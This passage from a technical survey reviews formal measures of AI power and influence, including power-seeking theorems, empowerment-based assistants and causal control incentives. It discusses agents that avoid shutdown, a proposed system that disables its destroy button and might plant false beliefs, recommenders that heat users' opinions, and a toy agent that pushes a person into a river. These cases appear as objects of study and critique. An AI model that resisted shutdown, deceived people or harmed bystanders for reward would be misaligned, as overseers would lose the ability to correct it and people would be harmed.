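Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how to train an agent to maximise plasticity. Their equation gives the value of a context $h$, meaning the state the agent has just been in and the action it took there:

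$$V(h) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(a' \mid h, s')}{q(a' \mid h)} + \gamma V(h')\right].$$

Here $s'$ is the new state and $a'$ is the next action, and together they form the next context $h'$. The denominator $q$ is the probability of the next action before the agent sees the new state, and the numerator is its probability afterwards. The agent therefore earns more when the new state strongly affects what it does. Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has a unique solution and that a deterministic policy can attain it, though they note that it does not match Abel and colleagues' definition exactly.

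In a world with two states and two actions, the resulting policy reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment was zero because Lucas and Precup measured the information that the policy actually sent, and a deterministic policy always sends none. The agent could still have influenced its environment by acting differently. In a larger grid, the agent could enter a room where it moved freely or one where every action sent it to a random square, and it headed for the random one. An agent that maximises plasticity seeks out surprises to react to, whether or not it learns anything useful from them.

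### Assistants that empower people

AI safety research mainly uses empowerment as a goal for assistants, which maximise a person's empowerment rather than their own. Such an assistant tries to keep the person's options open, so it doesn't have to guess what the person wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues trace the idea to 2017, when Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed that robots keep their humans' empowerment high, as a substitute for Asimov's laws of robotics. Later systems replaced channel capacity with quantities that are easier to compute, such as the variety of states the person could reach. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that increasing people's empowerment does not necessarily help them get what they want.

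In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) model each agent's actions as interference that lowers the capacity of every other agent's channel. When they joined two simulated agents by a tendon and had each maximise its own empowerment, agents of similar strength cooperated, but if one was stronger, it came to dominate the other.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant that empowers one user affects a bystander. They generated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes, in which a user and a bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. They trained an assistant to maximise the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment under this assistant and under one that acted at random. They also trained other assistants to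 help the user reach an inferred goal. The table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than the random one.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to maximise the user's empowerment | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
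| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The training objective did not include the bystander's empowerment. In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on it for the rest of the episode, although it had no information that this was anyone's goal. In another, it left the bystander stuck in a corner because the user had nothing to gain from that corner. In both layouts, the assistant affected the bystander without aiming to, although it did have a goal of its own.

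Freezing is less clear-cut. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-serving assistants froze the bystander because its movements got in the user's way. If so, training selected freezing as a means of helping the user. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, which may have given the empowerment assistants less reason to freeze it.

The percentages count how often the bystander lost any empowerment, not how much it lost. They also depend on the shortcut Jung and colleagues warn against. In the estimate, each possible first move gets equal weight, everybody moves at random for the next two steps, and empowerment is measured by how well the first move predicts where the bystander ends up. A bystander with one valuable way out among many useless moves would get a low score.

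The rates also depend heavily on the layouts. The generator boxed the user in at the start, so the assistant always had something to fix. The user's assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of another 110 layouts, where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. Yang and colleagues then trained an assistant on the sum of the two people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the others, but the user reached fewer goals.

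## Option-based power as the range of goals an agent could achieve

Empowerment measures how many futures an agent can choose between, but not how valuable that choice is to it. Option-based power measures how well the agent could achieve many different goals from its current state, averaged across those goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) developed a version, written POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to make the idea of *instrumental convergence* precise. This is the claim that most intelligent agents will pursue certain things, including power, because they are useful for so many goals.

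### From average value to POWER

A goal here is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can expect when it starts in state $s$. Averaging this value over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ gives the *average optimal value*, $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}[V^*_R(s,\gamma)]$.

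Turner and colleagues point out two faults in this as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't control. It also tends to grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, because the agent adds up rewards over an ever longer future. Their Definition 5.2 removes the initial reward and rescales the rest. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and a distribution of bounded rewards,

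$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) := \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{r}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{f}\in\mathcal{F}(s)} \tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\big(\mathbf{f}(\gamma)-\mathbf{e}_s\big)^{\top}\mathbf{r}\Big] = \tfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The vector $\mathbf{r}$ lists the reward of each state. Each $\mathbf{f}$ in $\mathcal{F}(s)$ lists how often one policy would visit each state, with later visits counting for less. The vector $\mathbf{e}_s$ represents the initial visit to $s$.

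Suppose the agent can move from $s$ to any of $n$ states, none of which it can ever leave, and that their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The best plan is to go to the state with the highest reward, $M$, and collect it from the next step onwards:

$$V^*_R(s,\gamma) = R(s) + \gamma M + \gamma^2 M + \dots = R(s) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}M.$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ and rescaling leaves $M$, so POWER is the average of $M$. All $n$ rewards fall below $x$ with probability $x^n$, which gives

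$$\mathrm{POWER} = \int_0^1 (1-x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

An agent with only one possible outcome scores 1/2, the average reward of the state it is stuck with. With two outcomes the score is 2/3, and with nine it is 9/10. Each additional option adds less than the one before. A traffic broadcaster that could settle the roads into either of two lasting patterns would score 2/3, compared with 1/2 for one that drivers ignored.

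POWER is a score for a state, averaged over goals the agent might have had, so an agent can have a high score without ever using its options.

### The power-seeking theorem

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about what optimal policies do. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states, A and B. It arrives in A and can either stay there or move to B for good. If any set of rewards makes shutting down strictly better than entering the room, swapping the rewards of A and the shutdown state makes entering better, because staying in A is then worth what shutting down was worth before, and shutting down is worth only what staying in A was worth.

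Swapping again restores the original rewards, so each reward function that favours shutdown has its own partner that favours the room. Shutdown is therefore better for at most half of the reward functions. It may well be better for fewer, because when B has the highest reward, a patient agent prefers the room both before and after the swap. If the three states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, an agent that cares only about the long run will shut down in two of the six possible orders.

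To generalise this, let $F_a$ be the set of visit lists for policies that start with action $a$. It *contains a copy* of $F_{a'}$ if swapping some pairs of states turns every list in $F_{a'}$ into one in $F_a$. When this holds, Proposition 6.9 gives two results for every discount factor:

- If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER as $a'$, on average over where each action leads, for most reward distributions.
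- If the agent at $s$ can reach the states beyond $a$ and $a'$ only by taking one of those actions or an equivalent one, then $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$, for most reward distributions.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. Take any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and list all the distributions $\mathcal{D}'$ that result from rearranging which states get which rewards. A quantity $f_1$ is at least $f_2$ for most distributions if, for every starting $\mathcal{D}$,

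$$\big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') > f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big| \;\ge\; \big|\{\mathcal{D}' : f_1(\mathcal{D}') < f_2(\mathcal{D}')\}\big|.$$

Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so the main result, Theorem 6.13, covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For these agents, the pattern of states they end up in has to match, but the route there can differ. If one set of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and neither shares states with any other pattern that could be uniquely best, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any one particular state, such as shutdown, which is usually modelled as a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run patterns available. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most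 reward functions, few of which resemble the game's real score.

Seeking POWER can still differ from acting optimally. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can go to a state with access to three lasting outcomes or to one with access to only two of them. With uniform rewards, these states have POWER of 3/4 and 2/3. Yet going to the state with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and is a detour for the rest. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to this choice because the two actions lead to overlapping outcomes.

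### Which goals to count

POWER depends heavily on the reward distribution. If every goal in the distribution rewards only being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest possible POWER. The theorem avoids favouring any one distribution by counting all rearrangements equally, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

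The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Its POWER also rises, reaching 9/10 with independent uniform rewards and nine states that the agent can move between or stay in, although the agent has no more influence on the outside world than it had when shut down.

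Thorstad argues that either the threat has an easy fix, which is to offer agents a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same. In the second case, we can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state. The objection seems right to me about the model's inputs, because independent rewards treat nine ways of counting sheep as being as different from one another as nine futures for the world.

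In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partially defends instrumental convergence without assuming rewards for intermediate states. He considers agents that maximise expected utility over final outcomes, with utilities drawn at random from any distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules none out and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all of them. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice lets the agent bring about every outcome distribution that another choice does, and more besides, an agent with randomly drawn utilities is more likely than not to take it.

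Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible situation by power can predict what random agents will choose. With four possible outcomes, for example, one situation might let an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which situation gives more useful power depends on what the agent wants. An agent that likes every outcome but one is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first situation, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. If it likes only one outcome, its chance is 1/3 in the first situation and 1/2 in the second.

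Tarsney thinks the prediction is more useful for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive. Where many agents limit one another's power, instrumental convergence may be of little help in predicting what they will do.

### Optimal agents and trained agents

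POWER assumes optimal play, but trained systems rarely learn optimal policies. Under this assumption, anyone can win the lottery, because some policy picks the winning ticket. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest a variant that replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. They describe an agent with five possible final outcomes, two of which it can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the agent scores 1/2 when it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy outcomes, and 5/6 if it learns to reach all five.

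The theorem is harder to extend, but in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to do so by considering the goals a system might learn in training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), they argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument does not require the agent to be optimal for its training reward, but it assumes that training gives the agent a goal. Alexander Turner, the original theorem's lead author, has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward. *The Veto Variable* treats as an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

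Turner and Prasad Tadepalli had earlier speculated that changing the reward function would train different internal goals into an advanced agent, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities. If so, most reward functions would produce agents that seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that this goes well beyond the proofs and needs its own argument. None of these results covers a system without a goal. Such a system could be in a state with high POWER, but the theorem would give no reason to expect it to seek more.

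### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad objects more broadly that the theorems support much less than the case for catastrophic risk requires. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

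Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. An agent with a dangerous goal would be harder to stop if it avoided shutdown, but this doesn't show that it would have such a goal. One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like the same toppings but would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to be at least partly competitive once agents want different things and won't defer to one another.

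Thorstad also questions what we can infer from the counting argument about any actual agent. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less. Most rearrangements of these values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has, so it would choose shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares this to someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but a decent person is still unlikely to harm her.

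Turner and colleagues concede that designers have some control over the reward function, but suspect it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, though he does not claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random. The risk therefore depends heavily on how tightly training controls a system's goals, and we can't determine that by counting reward functions.

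### Individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keep the idea of averaging over possible goals but apply it to people, and drop the assumption of optimal play. They want an AI system to protect people's power without having to know what each person wants. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which it counts as achieved, and a person's capability to attain it from state $s$ is

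$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in g,\\ 0 & \text{if the process has ended without reaching } g,\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for delay. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 only when the goal is out of reach, and to be 1 only when it has been met. From any other state, capability must depend only on the capabilities the person might have at the next step, and rise continuously as those capabilities rise. Another axiom makes comparisons between two situations ignore whatever they share. Many formulas satisfy all these axioms, so Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest.

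They then combine the capabilities into one score for *individual power*,

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^z, \qquad z > 1.$$

A second set of axioms leads to this formula, apart from the choice of unit and the value of $z$.

| What the axioms require | What follows |
|---|---|
| All goals count alike, more capability means more power, comparisons ignore a goal on which two situations are equal, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | The score depends on a sum of one term per goal |
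| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power | The terms grow faster than in proportion to capability |
| Discounting every capability by the same factor never changes which situation ranks higher | Each term is a power of $C_g$, with $z$ above 1 |
| Power in two independent parts of life adds up | The score is the logarithm of the sum |

A person who can be sure of attaining any of $k$ goals has $\log_2 k$ bits of power. A larger exponent $z$ gives less weight to goals the person is less likely to attain. With $z = 1$, four goals that each have a 50% chance of being attained are worth one bit, the same as two certain goals. With $z = 2$, they are worth zero bits.

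Heitzig and Potham favour $z = 2$, partly because of a symmetry. If chance picks evenly among $k$ outcomes whatever the person does, and the person has not yet attained any of them, the score is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the score for full control. In the full measure, the score cannot fall below zero because the current state always satisfies at least one goal.

The expectation in $C_g$ uses a model of how this person would behave in pursuit of the goal, including their mistakes, social norms and expectations about others. For example, if someone picks from a menu of $k$ options and is $e^{\beta}$ times as likely to pick the one they want as any given alternative, their power is greatest when $k = (e^{\beta}-1)/(z-1)$. With $\beta = 3$ and $z = 2$, the best menu has about 19 options. The person gets what they want 53% of the time and has 2.4 bits of power. With 100 options, they succeed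 only 17% of the time and have 1.5 bits. If they always picked the option they wanted, the larger menu would give them 6.6 bits and the smaller one 4.2, so an assistant that assumed perfect choice would keep adding options. For a fully rational person making a single choice, individual power is at least as large as a version of empowerment that penalises noise.

The choice of goals raises the Dreamland problem again. If the list contains many variants of one goal, a person who can attain that goal gets a higher score. Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the AI system's model of the world as a possible goal, but the score would then depend on how finely the model divides the world.

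### Side effects of protecting people's power

Heitzig and Potham propose that an AI system should favour actions that increase people's long-term power, with extra weight on those who have least. As a side effect, in a small model with a pause button and a destroy button, the system usually disables the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently deprive the person of its help. It leaves the pause button working unless the person is too likely to press it or loses too much power while the system is paused. In one numerical example, the system's help raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, and it allows pausing only if the chance of being paused at each opportunity is below about one in eleven.

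They also expect, without a formal analysis, that the system could gain more power than the people it helps. For example, it might share research findings that only it can understand well enough to use. It might also give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to attain their goals. Power could also shift between people or generations.

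Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase people's total power as the formula measures it. This reassurance is weak, because they also expect the formula to leave out some important aspects of power, and advise against maximising it fully for that reason. To discourage deception, they suggest penalising the system for any difference between what people believe about one another and what the system's model predicts.

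## Causal models of influence and of the incentive to use it

POWER and individual power score an agent's whole situation. They do not measure how strongly the agent affects one variable, such as a viewer's opinions, or whether it gains anything by doing so. Researchers study these two questions separately, using *structural causal models*. Such a model contains a set of variables and, for each one, a function that sets its value from its direct causes and random noise. An intervention replaces one of these functions with a fixed value. If the noise is also held fixed, the model gives a person's potential outcomes.

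### How strongly one variable affects another

The simplest measure of strength is the *average treatment effect*. For a cause $X$ that is either off (0) or on (1), it is

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=0)].$$

This is Dahl's $M$ with interventions in place of ordinary conditional probabilities, so it is again −0.50 for the warning in the traffic experiment.

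Hardt and colleagues note that the average inside their definition of performative power generalises this quantity. Suppose each participant's data point is a single number, such as hours of viewing, and the distance is the absolute difference. For an action $f$,

$$\bar d(f) = \frac1n\sum_{u}\mathbb{E}\,\big|z_f(u)-z(u)\big| \;\ge\; \Big|\frac1n\sum_{u}\mathbb{E}\big[z_f(u)-z(u)\big]\Big|.$$

The right-hand side is the size of the average treatment effect of switching from the current system to $f$. The two sides are equal if $f$ never moves some people up and others down. Performative power extends the left-hand side to data that are not single numbers and takes the largest value over the action set.

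The treatment effect can be zero when the left-hand side is large, as with the ranking that adds four hours for half the viewers and subtracts four for the other half. If we can tell the two groups apart beforehand, we can average within each and find effects of +4 and −4 hours, which *Active and Passive Causal Inference Learning* (2023) calls conditional average treatment effects. Otherwise we need a measure that compares whole distributions.

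Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed one that they call *information flow*. They start from the way hydrologists trace a river, by adding a dye that the water does not normally contain and looking for it downstream. The flow from $X$ to $Y$ is

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y \mid do(x))\,\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\,p(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

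Information flow is the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ if somebody set $X$ at random, choosing each value as often as it normally occurs. Choosing the frequencies that maximise it would give the channel capacity, which empowerment uses. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) calls mutual information the factual influence and capacity the potential influence. Information flow, like directed information, is zero for a platform that never varies its ranking.

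Information flow can distinguish systems whose observed behavior is identical. Ay and Polani describe two variables that always have opposite values and swap them at every step. The variables might be copying each other, or each might be flipping on its own. Transfer entropy, a relative of directed information, is zero in both cases because each variable's own past predicts its next value. The information flow between them is one bit if they copy each other and zero if each flips on its own.

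Janzing and colleagues measure the strength of a single arrow in the causal graph. They treat the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ as a wire, cut it, and feed the loose end with random values that have the same frequencies as $X$ but are independent of everything else. The strength is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the original distribution and the one after the cut, meaning the average number of extra bits needed to describe data from the first with a code designed for the second. If $Y$ has one other cause, $Z$, this is

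$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\log_2 \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(y \mid x',z)\,P(x')}.$$

In the example, $X$ is whether a patient gets vaccinated, $Y$ is infection and $Z$ is age. Cutting the arrow corresponds to handing out the same number of vaccines at random, regardless of who wanted one.

### Two apps that swap places

The two information measures can rank the same two influences in different orders. Suppose a coin flip decides whether to turn on the app that sends every driver down the road they would not have picked, and each driver is equally likely to prefer either road. A second app flips a coin to choose which road to recommend, and drivers follow its advice 89% of the time.

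| App | Average treatment effect on taking the left road | Information flow | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses each driver's choice | 0 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Names a road | 0.78 | 0.50 bits | 0.50 bits |

The reversing app has no information flow because a driver is equally likely to end up on either road whether the app is on or off. Its arrow strength is one bit because the driver's preference and the app's setting together determine the road, but when the arrow is cut, both roads are equally likely given the preference alone. Janzing and colleagues use the same logical relationship, an exclusive-or, to argue that a measure of strength should detect such an arrow.

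Which ranking is more useful depends on what the operator knows. An operator who can only switch the reversing app on or off for everybody cannot change how many drivers take each road. An operator who knows each driver's preference can send everybody left by switching it on only for those who would go right. An experiment that switched the app on for everybody would find a treatment effect of zero, even though targeted use can put every driver on the same road.

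Ay and Polani also define a version of the flow that holds other variables fixed. With the driver's preference held fixed, this version is one bit for the reversing app when a coin decides whether the app is on. It falls to zero once the operator personalises the app, because fixing the preference then also fixes the app's setting. Janzing and colleagues object to the measure partly for this reason. The arrow strength is still one bit when the app is personalised.

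Neither measure of influence is neutral. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) points out that information flow describes a disturbed system, so it is unclear how much we can learn from it about the undisturbed one. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends stating, for any such measure, an easily interpretable causal question that it answers.

### Control as a reduction in uncertainty

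Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, start from a more specific question, which is how much less uncertain an outcome becomes when we set one of its possible causes. Their *causal entropy* $H_c$ is the average entropy of $Y$ after someone sets $X$, and the *causal information gain* is the reduction from the current entropy:

$$I_c = H(Y) - H_c(Y \mid do(X \sim X')),$$

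where $X'$ specifies how often to choose each value.

An ice-cream shop whose sales depend on the weather and on advertising illustrates causal information gain. The number of people wearing shorts has 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales, compared with 0.41 bits for advertising, so choosing by mutual information would favour handing out shorts. The causal information gain is zero for shorts and still 0.41 bits for advertising.

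Causal information gain measures how much easier people become to predict, so it is closer to what a forecaster gains from steering them than to how far an operator can move them. If all drivers now take the left road and an app would send them all to the right one, the gain is zero, because their choice is certain both before and after. If the app would instead split them evenly at random, the gain is −1 bit. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that the gain can be negative.

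### Influence as a reward

A measure of influence can also become something an agent pursues. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paid simulated agents for influencing one another. They added to agent $k$'s ordinary reward a weighted bonus,

$$c^k = \sum_{j\neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\,\Big\|\,\sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big].$$

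The first distribution gives the probabilities of agent $j$'s actions given $k$'s actual action. The second averages over the actions $k$ might have taken. The bonus is large when $k$'s action makes $j$ behave unusually, and on average it equals the mutual information between their actions.

In the traffic example, if a coin decides between the bare tip and the warning, agents take the named road 29% of the time overall. The warning lowers this to 4% and would earn a bonus of 0.30 bits per agent influenced. The bare tip raises it to 54% and would earn 0.20 bits. The average of the two bonuses is the 0.25 bits of mutual information calculated earlier. The bonus does not depend on whether the traffic gets better or worse.

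Jaques and colleagues tested the bonus in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. Groups that included agents with the bonus eventually collected significantly more than groups trained without it. In one game, the influencing agent learned to move only when it was chasing an apple. A neighbour could therefore tell from its movements whether there were apples outside the neighbour's own field of view.

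They acknowledge that an agent might also influence others in uncooperative ways. In a second experiment, they gave the agents a message channel and argued that this removes the risk, because listeners learn only from the game's own reward and can ignore messages that don't help them. In one of the games, the best setting trained the messages on influence alone. The argument depends on listeners having learned which messages help. The GPT agents in the traffic experiment could also have ignored the warning, but they followed it and ended up in a traffic jam.

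### Whether an agent gains by its influence

Most systems get no explicit reward for influence, but they may still benefit from it. Researchers analyse this with *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs that include decision nodes, for choices the agent makes, and utility nodes, for what it tries to maximise. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent knows when it chooses. A *structural causal influence model* adds a function for every node except the decision, whose function is supplied by a policy.

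Suppose a recommender chooses between a calm post and a provocative one to maximize clicks. Calm posts leave the user's opinions moderate, while provocative ones make them heated. The click rates are as follows.

| Post | Clicks if opinions are moderate | Clicks if opinions are heated |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 45% | 35% |
| Provocative | 40% | 60% |

The provocative post is the best choice, with a click rate of 60%. If the user saw this post but kept the opinions they would have had after the calm one, the click rate would be 40%. The recommender therefore gains 20 percentage points through its effect on opinion.

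Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, turn this comparison into a definition. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$, in a situation where it observes $\mathbf{pa}^D$, if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}^D]$$

for some alternative decision $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ took the value it would have had under $d$, while everything else followed from the actual decision.

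The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers effects that reduce the agent's utility. If moderate users clicked on provocative posts 70% of the time, the provocative post would still be the best choice at 60%, but the recommender would lose 10 percentage points by making opinions more heated. It would have an "incentive" on opinion in the technical sense, even though it would do better if opinions did not change.

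Everitt and colleagues prove that one can check for this incentive from the graph alone. A diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path

$$D \dashrightarrow X \dashrightarrow U$$

from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. One direction is straightforward. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, changing the decision leaves $X$ as it was, and if no path leads from $X$ to $U$, changing $X$ leaves the utility as it was. Either way, the two expectations are equal. For the other direction, they show how to choose functions for any diagram with such a path so that the incentive appears.

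A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, and a particular system may not have one. The criterion also does not measure the incentive's strength, and it depends on a correct graph. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) offers a procedure for constructing part of the graph. It adds a value node for each variable that contributes value directly, with arrows to the node from that variable and its immediate effects. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) describes diagrams with several decision-makers, which would suit a recommender whose users respond strategically.

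Even a correct diagram only shows what the best decision would gain, and a trained system may never find that decision. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive for a related reason. It argues that an incentive has no effect unless it enters the agent's decision problem, so it proposes adding incentives to a running agent and measuring whether they change its behaviour.

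### Wanting control and being able to use it

An older concept, *value of control*, leaves out the agent's limitations. A variable has positive value of control if the agent could get more utility by setting that variable however it liked:

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] < \max_{\pi,\,g^X} \mathbb{E}_\pi[U_{g^X}],$$

where $g^X$ is any new rule for setting $X$. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that by this standard a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it has no way of bringing that about. In the same way, a recommender might do better if its users had arrived with different opinions, but it cannot change the opinions they arrived with.

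The graphical test for value of control requires only a path from $X$ to $U$, after removing any arrows into the decision that carry no useful information. Every variable that passes the test for an instrumental control incentive therefore passes this one too. In a particular model, however, the incentive can exist without any value of control. The recommender in the table already gets 60%, the highest rate available, by heating opinions. Setting opinions directly would add nothing, even though the recommender relies on changing them.

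### Removing the incentive

Since the incentive requires a path to utility, a designer can remove it by changing what the agent maximises. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains nothing by changing those preferences. This works only if the predictions exclude the effects of earlier posts on the user.

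*MONA* (2025) applies the same criterion to agents that act over many steps. An ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive on every later state and reward. *MONA* trains each action only on its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer, who can consider long-term consequences. The agent then has an incentive to control the state its action leads to directly, but not the states after that, even though its actions still affect them.

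Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a general method for parts of the world that they call *delicate*. These are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as political beliefs may be. Under a *path-specific objective*, the designer scores each action $a$ by

$$U_{Z_{\bar a},\,a},$$

the utility it would bring if the delicate variables $Z$ developed as they would have under a default action $\bar a$. With the calm post as the default, the provocative post scores 40% and the calm one 45%, so the recommender switches to the calm post. Provocative posts would still heat opinions, but the recommender no longer gets credit for it.

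Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects the 10 points. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long way, because it scores the short way as if the person were still blocking it.

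When this second agent acted at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. Its average reward rose to 1.43. The objective stopped it from creating the opportunity deliberately, but not from using one that arose by chance.

The designer also has to estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted policy, predicting how the delicate variables normally change, or freezing them at their current values. For effects that unfold over more than one step, no experiment can determine the answer without further assumptions.

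### Moving a variable without an incentive

A path-specific objective removes the incentive to heat opinions, but opinions may become heated anyway. Suppose moderate users click on provocative posts 50% of the time instead of 40%, and the other rates stay the same. Under the path-specific objective, the provocative post now scores 50% and the calm one 45%. The recommender chooses the provocative post for its direct appeal and heats opinions as much as an ordinary click-maximiser would. Its performative power over opinions is the same under either objective, as long as it can choose between the same two posts.

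The definition deliberately leaves out such side effects. Everitt and colleagues point out that every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way even though the agent has no incentive to control it, because the variable does not affect utility.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever a recommender showed them, and the researchers periodically replaced the worst recommenders with copies of the best. In the path-specific versions, they scored each recommender as if it had not influenced its users' preferences. This slowed but did not stop the drift in preferences, and it did not meaningfully reduce accuracy. A recommender that predicted well tended to show people the same topics repeatedly, which strengthened their interest in those topics. Even random recommendations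 caused some drift.

Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the delicate variable is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influences from many directions. But they also imagine a user who would be radicalised by the content they find most interesting. A recommender could radicalise this user just by serving their current interests. One example like this can show that a variable is unstable, but they regard proving stability as an open problem.

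## Whether the measures agree

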